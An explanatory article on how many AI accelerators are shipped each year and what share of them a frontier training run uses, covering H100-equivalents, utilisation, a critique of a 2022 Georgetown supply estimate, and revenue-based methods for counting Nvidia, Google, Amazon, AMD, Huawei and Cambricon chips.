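# AI accelerator supply and the share that one frontier training run uses

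## What does it mean to ask what share of the world's AI chips a training run uses?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning. A training run is the continuous computation, usually weeks or months long, in which many accelerators work together to produce one AI model. Companies also use the same kinds of chip to try out ideas before the run and, afterwards, for inference, which means answering users' requests with the finished model. The share of the world's chips that a run uses is the run's chip use divided by some measure of supply, and it depends heavily on what each figure includes.

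The share matters for access to frontier training, meaning the training of models at or near the highest capability of the day. If one run takes only a small part of the world's chip supply, who can train depends more on money, contracts and the difficulty of getting enough chips into one place than on world output. The share also matters for regulation, because the smaller it is, the more chips unrelated to frontier training a general hardware rule affects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says governments can detect large-scale AI work partly because it often needs thousands of chips in one power-hungry data center.

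### Thousands of chips in step

The main processor of an ordinary computer, its CPU, handles any kind of task. Amazon compares it to a skilled craftsperson who does one job at a time, and a graphics processing unit, or GPU, to an assembly line that does thousands of simple jobs at once. Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers, so a GPU is much better suited to it. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples of AI chips. Google and Amazon designed their chips for machine learning, while Nvidia's descend from graphics hardware.

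Engineers count a training run's work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it does per second (FLOP/s). For example, a single chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 317 years to finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips.

Dividing a training run among many chips adds delays. In each step of training, every chip works on its own piece of the model or its own batch of data, then exchanges results with others. The next step has to wait for this exchange, so one slow connection can hold up the whole group. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta dealt with this problem in clusters that fill several buildings. Compared with the delay for messages between GPUs in the same rack (a cabinet of servers), the delay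 is 7 times as long between racks in the same zone of a building, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings, mostly because the messages pass through more switches and longer cables. New communication software alone cut the time of a training step for Meta's Llama 4 models by up to 12 percent. Smaller clusters have the same problem. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), which covers the training of the Apertus models on a supercomputer with up to 4,096 GPUs, reports that communication between the chips limited the work more than their peak speed did.

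The chips in a training run sit close together because they have to work in step. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A developer can spread one run over several sites, but each extra link adds a possible point of failure, and Epoch AI's best guess was that single-site training would remain the norm for two years after it wrote. Dividing a run's chips by the world's supply can therefore mislead, because installed chips are not interchangeable. A thousand accelerators scattered over fifty buildings count toward the total, but they could not readily host a run that needs a thousand working in step.

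### Owning and renting

Most accelerators belong to hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud services and data centers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. All of them except Meta rent out much of what they own. According to the notes to Epoch AI's database of chip owners, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies. A laboratory inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, uses the chips its parent allots to it. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, and DeepMind cannot use those chips during the lease.

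"A company's fleet" can therefore mean the chips it owns or the chips it uses. A chip that Amazon leases to Anthropic is part of Amazon's fleet under the first meaning and Anthropic's under the second. Both counts are correct, but adding them together would count the chip twice.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models from their own data centers, which makes it unclear whether the developer or the cloud company should count as the user of those chips. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI follows each developer's accounting. It includes these chips for Anthropic, which pays for them, and tries to exclude them for OpenAI, which did not pay for the ones Microsoft used. Epoch AI thinks this choice could change its estimates for the two companies by around 10 to 25 percent.

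### Peak speed and utilisation

A chip's advertised speed depends on the number format and on whether the figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that are zero in a set pattern. NVIDIA lists its H100, a 2022 GPU that has become the industry's standard for comparison, at 3,958 teraFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP per second) with 8-bit numbers and 1,979 with 16-bit numbers. Numbers with fewer bits (binary digits) are less precise but faster to process, and as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. Both of NVIDIA's figures assume sparsity. Ordinary training doesn't use it, so the speeds fall by half, to 1,979 teraFLOP/s in 8-bit and about 990 in 16-bit. The figure 1,979 can therefore refer to either the chip's 16-bit speed with sparsity or its 8-bit speed without it.

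No real run keeps its chips at peak speed. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that goes into useful training arithmetic, and *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that train and run language models, defines it in just this way. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) writes the same quantity in terms of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads:

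$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP per token}}{\text{peak FLOP/s}}$$

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, or 600 billion FLOP per token for this model. If a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s processes 600 tokens a second, it does 3.6 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, and its utilisation is 36 percent.

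A run at 36 percent utilisation occupies all of its chips. Nobody else can use them in the meantime, so they count in full towards the run's share of supply. Utilisation may be low because a chip is waiting for other chips, or because it fetches numbers from its own memory more slowly than it could multiply them. In the second case, a monitor can show the GPU as busy while utilisation falls, so 36 percent utilisation does not mean that the chip sits idle for most of the day.

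Comparisons can also mislead when they use peaks at different precisions. *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides useful work by the 16-bit peak. An H100's 8-bit peak is twice as high, so dividing the same work by that peak turns 36 percent into 18, even though the run is performing no worse.

### H100-equivalents

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a simple count can mislead. The usual unit is therefore the H100-equivalent (H100e), which counts each chip by its peak speed relative to one H100. Epoch AI compares speeds in 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity, or uses 16-bit speeds for chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic.

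Google Cloud lists the 8-bit peak of Google's TPU7x, also known as Ironwood, as 4,614 teraFLOP/s. That is about 2.33 times the H100's 1,979 teraFLOP/s, so 1,000 of these TPUs count as 2,330 H100e. Older chips count for less. Google's TPU v3 has a peak of 123 teraFLOP/s, so it would take about sixteen of them to match the peak of one H100. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes a database that counts each TPU v3 as 0.06 H100e.

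The share depends on whether one counts chips or H100e. In a world with 100,000 accelerators, half of them H100s and half TPU7x chips, a run on 1,000 of the TPUs would use 1 percent of the chips but 1.4 percent of the H100e. Developers tend to train their largest models on recent hardware, so the share in H100e should be the larger of the two in most real cases. It is a mistake to divide a run measured in one unit by a supply measured in the other.

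H100e measures only peak arithmetic performance. It leaves out how much memory a chip has, how quickly it reads that memory and how well it communicates with other chips nearby, all of which affect how much work the chip does in practice. These omissions matter enough for inference that Epoch AI's *AI chips* page now lists a separate index that accounts for memory and communication.

### What goes on top and what goes underneath

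The narrowest numerator counts only the chips used for the final training run. A wider one adds the developer's other research, including the experiments and abandoned attempts that came before the run, and the widest also adds the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* uses the widest numerator for OpenAI, dividing everything the company uses for research, training and inference by the world's working stock of AI chips. This is a good way to measure a company's share of the world's AI chips, but the result would be far too high as an estimate of one training run's share.

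The term "the final run" is a little imprecise, because developers now train models in stages and may use different chips for each. Reflection, which makes models that anyone can download, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it first trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, then put it through a second phase of training. It followed these with four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens what worked, on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. The share calculated for Beam therefore depends on which of these stages are counted.

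The main choice of denominator is between shipments and the installed base. Shipments are the chips delivered in a period, such as a year. The installed base is every chip delivered so far that is in place and working. The ratio between them depends on how fast shipments grow. If shipments double every year, this year's deliveries roughly equal all earlier deliveries combined, so the base is about twice the year's shipments. If shipments stay level and chips last five years, the base is five times the year's shipments, so a run's share of the base is a fifth of its share of shipments.

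Adding up past shipments only approximates the installed base. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips can take weeks or months more to start running in a data center. In addition, You and colleagues do not explicitly subtract Nvidia chips that have failed or been retired. Both effects make the running total larger than the number of chips in use.

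A smaller denominator, such as one company's fleet or one site, answers a more local question. With invented numbers, the same run can look negligible or enormous:

| What goes on top | Installed base (100,000 chips) | Year's shipments (50,000) | Developer's fleet, mostly rented (10,000) | One site (2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run: 1,000 chips | 1% | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| All research, with the run: 4,000 chips | 4% | 8% | 40% | does not fit |
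| All the developer's computing: 10,000 chips | 10% | 20% | 100% | does not fit |

### Share of chips and share of chip-time

The share also depends on whether time is counted. While the run lasts, it uses the 1,000 chips in the table's first row, or 1 percent of the installed base. This is its share of chips. If the run lasts three months, those chips are free for other work during the remaining nine months of the year. The run's share of chip-time is the chip-hours it uses divided by all the chip-hours available in a year. Here that share is 0.25 percent, because the run uses 1,000 chips for a quarter of the year and 100,000 chips are available for the whole year.

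The two measures diverge when a developer uses more chips to finish sooner. If 2,000 chips are put on the same job and utilisation holds up, it finishes in six and a half weeks. Its share of chips doubles to 2 percent, but its share of chip-time stays at 0.25 percent. Share of chips is the better guide to whether anyone can assemble the cluster, and share of chip-time is the better guide to how many such runs a year's computing could support. Reflection's four weeks on 10,500 GPUs, for instance, come to about 7 million chip-hours, as much as some 800 chips would provide running continuously for a year.

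When supply is growing fast, the year's chip-hours also depend on when the chips arrive. An installed base that grows steadily from 50,000 chips in January to 100,000 in December provides as many chip-hours as 75,000 chips running all year. The three-month run on 1,000 chips therefore uses 0.33 percent of the year's chip-hours, rather than the 0.25 percent it would use if all 100,000 chips had been running since January.

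## How did a 2022 study reach 35 million chips a year, and why did its forecast fail?

Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated in *AI and Compute* that about 35 million AI accelerators reached data centers every year. They mainly asked how much longer the computing used to train record-setting AI models could keep growing as fast as it had since 2012, and they thought it could do so for a few years at most. They calculated that if this growth continued, by December 2025 a single model would need every accelerator in every data center for three years.

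The supply estimate was probably more than ten times too high, so a training run that appeared to use 0.2 percent of a year's chips actually used several percent. The forecast for December 2025 was thousands of times larger than any known training run that year, mainly because it assumed that training compute would keep growing at a rate that had already begun to slow. The supply error contributed little to that gap.

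### From 123 million GPUs to 35 million accelerators

Most chip companies don't publish how many AI accelerators they sell, so Lohn and Musser started from a press report of how many GPUs of all kinds manufacturers shipped in the second quarter of 2021. They had to narrow that number down because most GPUs go into personal computers, gaming machines and cryptocurrency mining.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
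|---|---|---|
| All GPUs shipped in one quarter | | 123 million |
| Nvidia's part of them | × 15.23% | 18.7 million |
| Nvidia's GPUs in a year | × 4 | 75 million |
| Nvidia's GPUs for data centers | × 37% | 28 million |
| All makers' accelerators for data centers | ÷ 80% | 35 million |

The last step divides Nvidia's 28 million chips by 0.8, because Nvidia reportedly had 80 percent of the market for AI processors in data centers. This gives a total of 35 million chips.

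Lohn and Musser offered this as a ballpark figure. It includes chips that suit inference better than training, and they noted that it therefore probably overstated the supply available for training. The much larger error is in the fourth row. Data centers brought in 37 percent of Nvidia's *revenue*, and the calculation treats this as 37 percent of its *chips*. The two shares are equal only if a data-center chip costs the same as a gaming chip. If $r$ is the data-center share of revenue, $p_d$ the price of a data-center chip and $p_c$ the price of a consumer chip, the data-center share of units is

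$$\frac{r/p_d}{r/p_d + (1-r)/p_c}$$

Suppose a data-center chip sells for $12,000 and a consumer chip brings Nvidia $250. Data centers, which provide 37 percent of revenue, would then receive only 1.2 percent of the chips. Out of 75 million GPUs a year, that is about 900,000, whereas 37 percent would be 28 million. The $250 is an invented price, but any realistic one gives a similar result because data-center chips sell for so much more.

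Lohn and Musser acknowledged in a footnote that high-end AI processors cost more than most consumer GPUs, so fewer of them probably reach data centers than they had calculated. They did not estimate how many fewer, because they thought the number would hardly affect the date they were forecasting.

### Checking the figure against revenue

Nvidia's revenue provides a quick check on the study's figure. Epoch AI estimates chip sales by dividing revenue by price. It puts Nvidia's revenue from data-center computing at $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023. Nvidia's main AI chip for most of that year was the A100, the H100's predecessor, which Epoch AI prices at $10,000 to $15,000. At those prices, $11.3 billion would buy about 750,000 to 1.1 million chips.

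This count is rough because Nvidia also sold some early H100s, which cost more and would lower the total, and some cheaper data-center GPUs, which Epoch AI leaves out and which would raise it. But no plausible mix of products gets to 28 million. Nvidia would have had to sell its data-center GPUs for an average of about $400 each, even with revenue from a year after the one Lohn and Musser were describing, when the market was larger.

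A second revenue figure supports the same conclusion. According to Evertiq's *AI data center chip demand to reach $151bn in 2029*, the research firm Omdia valued the whole market for AI data-center chips at just under $10 billion in 2022. That would be less than $300 per chip for 35 million chips. Omdia must define the market more narrowly than Nvidia defines its computing revenue, since Omdia's total for all companies is below Nvidia's alone.

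*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* uses a method from Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz to estimate that high-end AI chips for data centers made up about 0.00026 percent of all chips produced in 2022. They were also less than 1 percent of high-end chips, meaning those made with a "7-nanometer" or finer process. If the world makes roughly a trillion chips a year, including the simplest ones in cars and appliances, 0.00026 percent is about 2.6 million AI chips. This is more than the revenue test gives, partly because it covers every maker, but only about a thirteenth of 35 million.

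Later sales make Lohn and Musser's estimate of 35 million chips in a single year, around 2021, look even less likely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites public estimates that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 H100s in 2023 and 2 million in 2024, during an AI boom. According to Epoch AI, the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million in total by late 2025.

### The share that one run would have taken

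Lohn and Musser estimated what future models might need using equations that OpenAI had published in 2020, which give the minimum compute for training a language model of a given size. A model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would need 7,600 GPUs for a year and cost about $200 million. A model with 100 trillion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-3, would need 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion.

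The 2022 study called 83,000 GPUs "only 0.2 percent" of the accelerators that went into the cloud each year, and concluded that a national government could afford them. The same number of GPUs would be about 8 percent of a supply of one million chips, or about 3 percent of 2.6 million.

These percentages also assume that the run lasts a full year, but developers usually want their models sooner. To finish in three months at the same utilisation, the run would need about 332,000 GPUs, or a third of annual supply at one million chips a year. Finding enough chips to train a 100-trillion-parameter model in 2022 would have been a serious problem, as well as paying for them, but Lohn and Musser's figure made money look like the only obstacle.

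The parameter counts soon went out of date. Google's Chinchilla showed that a smaller model could outperform a larger one if it trained on more data. Lohn (2023) later explained in *Scaling AI* that the best models often had fewer parameters than those of earlier years. The compute estimate has proved more accurate. Lohn and Musser assumed each GPU would do 163 teraFLOP/s of useful work, a speed researchers had measured on A100s. At that speed, 83,000 GPUs do about 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The largest known training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

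### Every accelerator for three years

The forecast for December 2025 depended on a growth rate from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, first published in 2018 as "AI and Compute". OpenAI compared the training compute of well-known AI systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. It counted the operations in each model where it could. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33 percent. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. It estimated that training compute had risen 300,000-fold over that period, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

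OpenAI thought this growth might continue for several more years. The largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, and companies already owned much larger inference fleets that they could switch to training. Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable.

Lohn and Musser projected the cost of training a model on the trend. At Google Cloud's prices, it would have been over $450 million at the end of 2021. By October 2024 it would have exceeded a year of spending on the Apollo program, measured as a share of the economy (equivalent to about $450 billion today), and by June 2026 it would have exceeded annual US GDP.

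The chips would run out slightly earlier. Accelerators conventionally last three years, so a supply of 35 million a year gives an installed base of 105 million. If all of them worked on one model for three years at 163 teraFLOP/s, they would do

$$1.05 \times 10^{8} \times 1.63 \times 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 9.5 \times 10^{7}\ \text{s} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The trend reaches this amount at about the date they gave. They put the compute for the largest model on the trend at just over a million petaFLOP/s-days at the end of 2021. (One petaFLOP/s-day is the work of a computer that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) Doubling every 3.4 months, compute would double about 14 times in the four years to the end of 2025. That multiplies it by about 18,000, to roughly 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

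Grok 4's training used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 3,200 times less than the study's figure. Lohn and Musser did the calculation to show that the trend had to break, and they expected it to break "well before 2026". They never expected anyone to train a model on every accelerator in the world. They were right that growth would slow, but their calculation badly overestimated how much of the world's chip supply training would soon need.

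### Why the supply error barely moved the date

When demand doubles every 3.4 months, even a huge error in the supply changes the date by only a few doublings. If the true supply differs from the estimate by a factor of $k$, the date moves by

$$3.4\ \text{months} \times \log_2 k$$

A tenfold error in the supply estimate shifts the date when the trend exhausts supply by about 11 months. Lohn and Musser similarly calculated that if they had underestimated supply by a factor of ten, the trend would exhaust it in December 2026 instead of December 2025. Falling prices had just as little effect on their cost forecast. Even if computing per dollar doubled every two years, the cost of a model would pass US economic output in May 2027, less than a year later than with constant prices.

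The 2022 study overestimated the chip supply, so correcting the number would have made its forecast worse by moving the predicted date earlier. With 2.6 million chips a year, the trend would have used up every accelerator around November 2024, and with one million, around July 2024.

The result is much more sensitive to the growth rate. If Lohn and Musser had kept their supply figure of 35 million chips a year, but had started from the compute GPT-3 actually used and doubled it every six months, they would have put the date at about 2031.

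### The trend that broke

When Lohn and Musser wrote, there were already signs of a slowdown. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days to train, while the trend implied that the largest model at the time of GPT-3's release would take 20,000. In 2021 Nvidia's researchers estimated that a trillion-parameter model would take 42,000. Lohn and Musser calculated that even if such a model had come out in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend. They took both cases as evidence that the slowdown might have begun, although elsewhere they described the 3.4-month doubling as continuing "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3.

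One month later, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which analyzed 123 AI systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original analysis. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. For the largest models, which they treated as a separate group beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, compute had doubled about every ten months. They also discuss a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years before, which would mean that growth at the very top had nearly stopped.

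Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples and to fitting one line to all the models. When companies began spending far more on a few projects in 2015 and 2016, the largest models jumped to 100 or 1,000 times the compute of ordinary ones. A single line from small models to AlphaGo Zero is too steep because it includes this jump as steady growth, while a line that starts at AlphaGo Zero is too flat. Their own ten-month figure comes from only 16 models, and they warn that the apparent slowdown among the largest might be noise.

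According to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, a summary of the same research, many analyses built on OpenAI's trend had assumed growth about twice as fast as it was. A factor of two in the doubling time makes a large difference over a few years. The table starts from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and projects five years of growth at each rate.

| Doubling time | Source | Growth in five years | Largest run in 2025 |
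|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI | about 200,000-fold | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 6 months | Sevilla and colleagues, all models | about 1,000-fold | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10 months | Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | 64-fold | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 24 months | Lyzhov | about 6-fold | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is closest to the six-month row, though two models are not enough to measure a growth rate. GPT-3 was already well below OpenAI's trend, yet projecting from it with a 3.4-month doubling time still gives a figure more than 100 times too high. The ten-month doubling time, which looked like the better guide to the largest models in 2022, gives a figure about 25 times too low.

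### What Lohn and Musser got right

The 2022 study predicted that compute would keep growing, but that the pace of the 2010s could not last and would probably slow rather than stop abruptly. Growth did slow in this way. In his 2023 follow-up, Lohn looked only at models that had used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. A line that bends where growth slows fitted them far better than a straight line.

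Lohn and Musser also gave three reasons for the slowdown, two of which can explain the early part of it. Training had become expensive, and it was hard to keep thousands of processors working together. Nvidia and Microsoft's Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 language model, was so large that each copy took up 280 GPUs. Lohn and Musser thought that traffic between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Engineers have since greatly reduced that obstacle, as Meta's later work on clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs shows.

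The world's supply of chips, the study's other explanation for the early slowdown, can hardly have caused it. At 163 teraFLOP/s per chip, training GPT-3 would take about 61 GPUs running for a year, or about 730 for a month, which is a tiny fraction of even one million chips. Individual buyers faced shortages and high prices in 2021, but the largest models needed far fewer chips than the world could produce.

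Lohn and Musser were less successful at predicting what would follow. They expected AI research to shift partly from "more compute" to better algorithms and more specialised models, and they advised governments to invest in talented researchers rather than simply try to outspend their rivals on computing. Algorithms improved, but developers also kept buying more chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the computing a dollar buys doubles only every two years or so, while training compute was doubling every six months. Ever-larger clusters made up the difference, and manufacturers expanded production to match. The forecast had assumed a constant supply of 35 million accelerators a year, but the real supply started far lower and then grew quickly. By the estimates above, H100 shipments alone quadrupled between 2023 and 2024.

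## How many AI accelerators are shipped each year, and how is that known?

Chip makers shipped roughly 9.6 million AI accelerators in 2025, with a combined peak speed equal to that of about 13 million H100s. In the first half of 2026, they shipped nearly as much computing power as in all of 2025. Both figures are estimates, because most makers don't publish how many chips they sell.

The fullest public count is the database of chip sales that Epoch AI last updated on November 24, 2026. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon. Different companies require different methods. Nvidia and AMD sell to outside customers, so dividing their revenue by a price gives an estimate of how many chips they sold. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so estimates for them rely on a supplier's accounts or an occasional company statement.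 For Huawei, the database relies on other analysts.

### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Nvidia reports its data-center computing revenue every quarter, separately from its revenue from networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to convert this computing revenue into a number of chips. It subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among Nvidia's chip models using what the company tells investors, and then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price.

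In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion. Taking off 3 percent for software and cloud services leaves $99.2 billion. About 13 percent of sales came from the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. Nvidia also reported $11 billion in sales of Blackwell, its next generation of chips, in the last quarter of the year. The rest came from the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory. With prices from the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, the calculation looks like this:

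| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million |
| Blackwell (B200) | $11.0 billion | $37,000 | 0.30 million |
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.0 million |

The full quarter-by-quarter model gives 3.8 million for calendar 2024. The small difference is mostly because Nvidia's fiscal year runs about a month later and so includes an extra month of Blackwell sales.

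Prices are the least reliable part of the calculation. Reported H100 prices in 2024 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000, and it was often unclear whether a figure was for the GPU alone or for its share of the price of a complete server. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for that year. $75.3 billion would buy 3.0 million chips at the lower price and 2.4 million at the higher one.

### Nvidia's own count

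Outsiders got a rare chance to check these estimates in late 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October, not counting China. Epoch AI's modeled estimates were 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs.

The two totals, 7 million and 6.84 million, differ by 2 percent. The gap is wider in computing power, because a Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100e. Huang's figures come to about 11.6 million H100e and the model's to 10.7 million, which is 7 percent less.

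Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Each Blackwell GPU contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and the slide's small print indicated that Nvidia counted each die as a GPU. By that count, a rack usually described as having 72 GPUs has 144. Multiplying 6 million by 2.5 H100e, the figure for a whole two-die GPU, overstates the total by about 7.6 million H100e, which is more than a third of everything sold by the end of 2025.

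The model's estimate of 2.54 million Blackwells, or 5.1 million dies, is too low. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because a chief executive would more likely round 5.1 million down to 5 million than up to 6 million. Epoch AI suggests that the model may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, which would also explain why its Hopper estimate is slightly high. The model's Blackwell prices may also be too high. They are based on the assumption that customers bought the GPUs in GB200 and GB300 systems, which include Nvidia's CPUs, and the same GPUs cost less when sold separately.

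Another sign that the model undercounts is Nvidia's statement that, by April 2025, hyperscalers were installing almost 1,000 of its 72-GPU racks every week. At that pace they would install up to 936,000 GPUs in a quarter, while the model's estimate for the second quarter of 2025 is about 650,000 Blackwells.

The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it seems, because Nvidia's disclosure influenced the model. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 for each of 4 million GPUs. Epoch AI attributed about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, which at $25,000 per GPU would mean 5 million GPUs, too many to round to 4 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026, after Epoch AI fixed an error that had inflated prices, the model's Hopper count rose above Nvidia's. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, which brought the count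 back down. The Blackwell estimate, which is still off by 15 percent, is therefore a better guide to the method's accuracy when no company statement is available.

### Google: the cost of making a chip

Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all advanced AI chips. Broadcom's revenue therefore includes what Google pays for TPUs. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that custom AI chips bring in 65 to 70 percent of such revenue and networking products the rest, so custom chips would account for $8 to 8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer for custom chips, spent about $1 billion with Broadcom that year, which leaves roughly $7 to 7.5 billion for Google.

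TPUs have no list price, so Epoch AI builds one from the bottom up. It adds the costs of the silicon, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and assembly and testing. Broadcom's gross margin, $m$, is the part of the price left after these production costs, so

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{production cost}}{1-m}$$

With a margin of 60 percent, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI thinks the margin could be 50 to 65 percent, which would make the price 2 to almost 2.9 times the production cost. Its central price estimates include $2,700 for the TPU v5e, a small chip for inference, and $12,000 for the much more powerful TPU v7. An outside research firm estimated $8,000 for the v7, but two other estimates were $12,000 and $13,000.

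Epoch AI also has to guess how many of each model Google bought. A dollar spent on the v5e buys more than four times as many chips as a dollar spent on the v7, but less than half as much computing power. If Epoch AI overestimates how much of the spending went to the v5e rather than the v7, it will therefore count too many chips and too few H100e. When it revised its assumptions about production and margins in January 2026, its estimate of Google's computing power rose by 36 percent, but its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5 percent.

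Google's purchases have since grown very fast. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the quarter before. Their total computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100 equivalents, because production had moved to more powerful chips. In all of 2023, Nvidia and Google together shipped only 1.3 million H100 equivalents.

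Broadcom's revenue makes the new figure plausible. According to TIKR, an investment-research site, Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue reached $16.7 billion in the fiscal quarter that ended in July. If custom chips still made up about two-thirds of this, they brought in $11 billion, or about $14,000 for each of the 800,000 TPUs. That is within Epoch AI's price range for the v7, $9,800 to $14,700. The true average is probably lower, because some of the revenue came from other customers. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's own chips during the quarter, as well as a newer TPU, the 8i. This is only a rough check, because Broadcom's fiscal quarter may not cover the same months as the TPU figure.

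### Amazon, AMD and the Chinese makers

The database's largest known error involved Amazon's chips. Epoch AI first estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from two data-center campuses built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite images and statements from Amazon suggested that these held about 1 million chips at the end of 2025. To scale this up to a total for Amazon, Epoch AI had to guess what share of Anthropic's capacity was on the two campuses and what share of Amazon's total went to Anthropic. In January 2026, this method gave an estimate of about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips.

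In February, Amazon told investors that 1.4 million of the chips had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate, which had been 1.8 times too high, to match. A later calculation from the same kind of evidence gave 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, so the true figure was close to the bottom of the range. Evidence from the campuses reliably showed that Amazon owned at least a million of the chips, but gave little indication of how many it owned elsewhere.

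Estimates of how many older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips Amazon deployed in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million. This uncertainty affects chip counts but has little effect on estimates of total computing power, because even a million of these chips equal only about 190,000 H100e.

AMD combines its AI GPUs with ordinary server processors in its financial reports, but it has said that the GPUs earned more than $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that AMD sold about 480,000 of them that year, based on a price of $10,000 to $15,000 for the main model, the MI300X, and less for some others. Huawei publishes no comparable figure. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000 and the US Commerce Department only 200,000. Epoch AI's own estimate is 800,000, or about 530,000 H100e. It thinks the Commerce Department's figure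 may cover only chips made entirely within China, since Huawei had also used imported parts.

Cambricon is the only one of the six to publish a full count. It reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025 in its annual report. About 7,000 were probably small chips for devices outside data centers, judging by how little revenue they brought in. The remaining 110,000 were the Siyuan 590, its AI accelerator, each equal to roughly a quarter of an H100e. Cambricon therefore sold under 30,000 H100e in 2025, about a day's worth of the world's shipments that year. For 2024, the annual report implies about 25,000 accelerators, and an estimate from the market-research firm IDC supports that number.

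### Shipments by year

Adding up the quarterly estimates gives the following totals.

| Period | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip | Makers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.9 million | 0.3 million | 0.3 | Nvidia; Google from October |
| 2023 | 2.3 million | 1.3 million | 0.6 | Nvidia and Google |
| 2024 | 8.3 million | 5.2 million | 0.6 | All six |
| 2025 | about 9.6 million | about 13 million | 1.4 | All six |
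| First half of 2026 | 5 to 7.5 million | about 12 million | 1.6 to 2.5 | All six |

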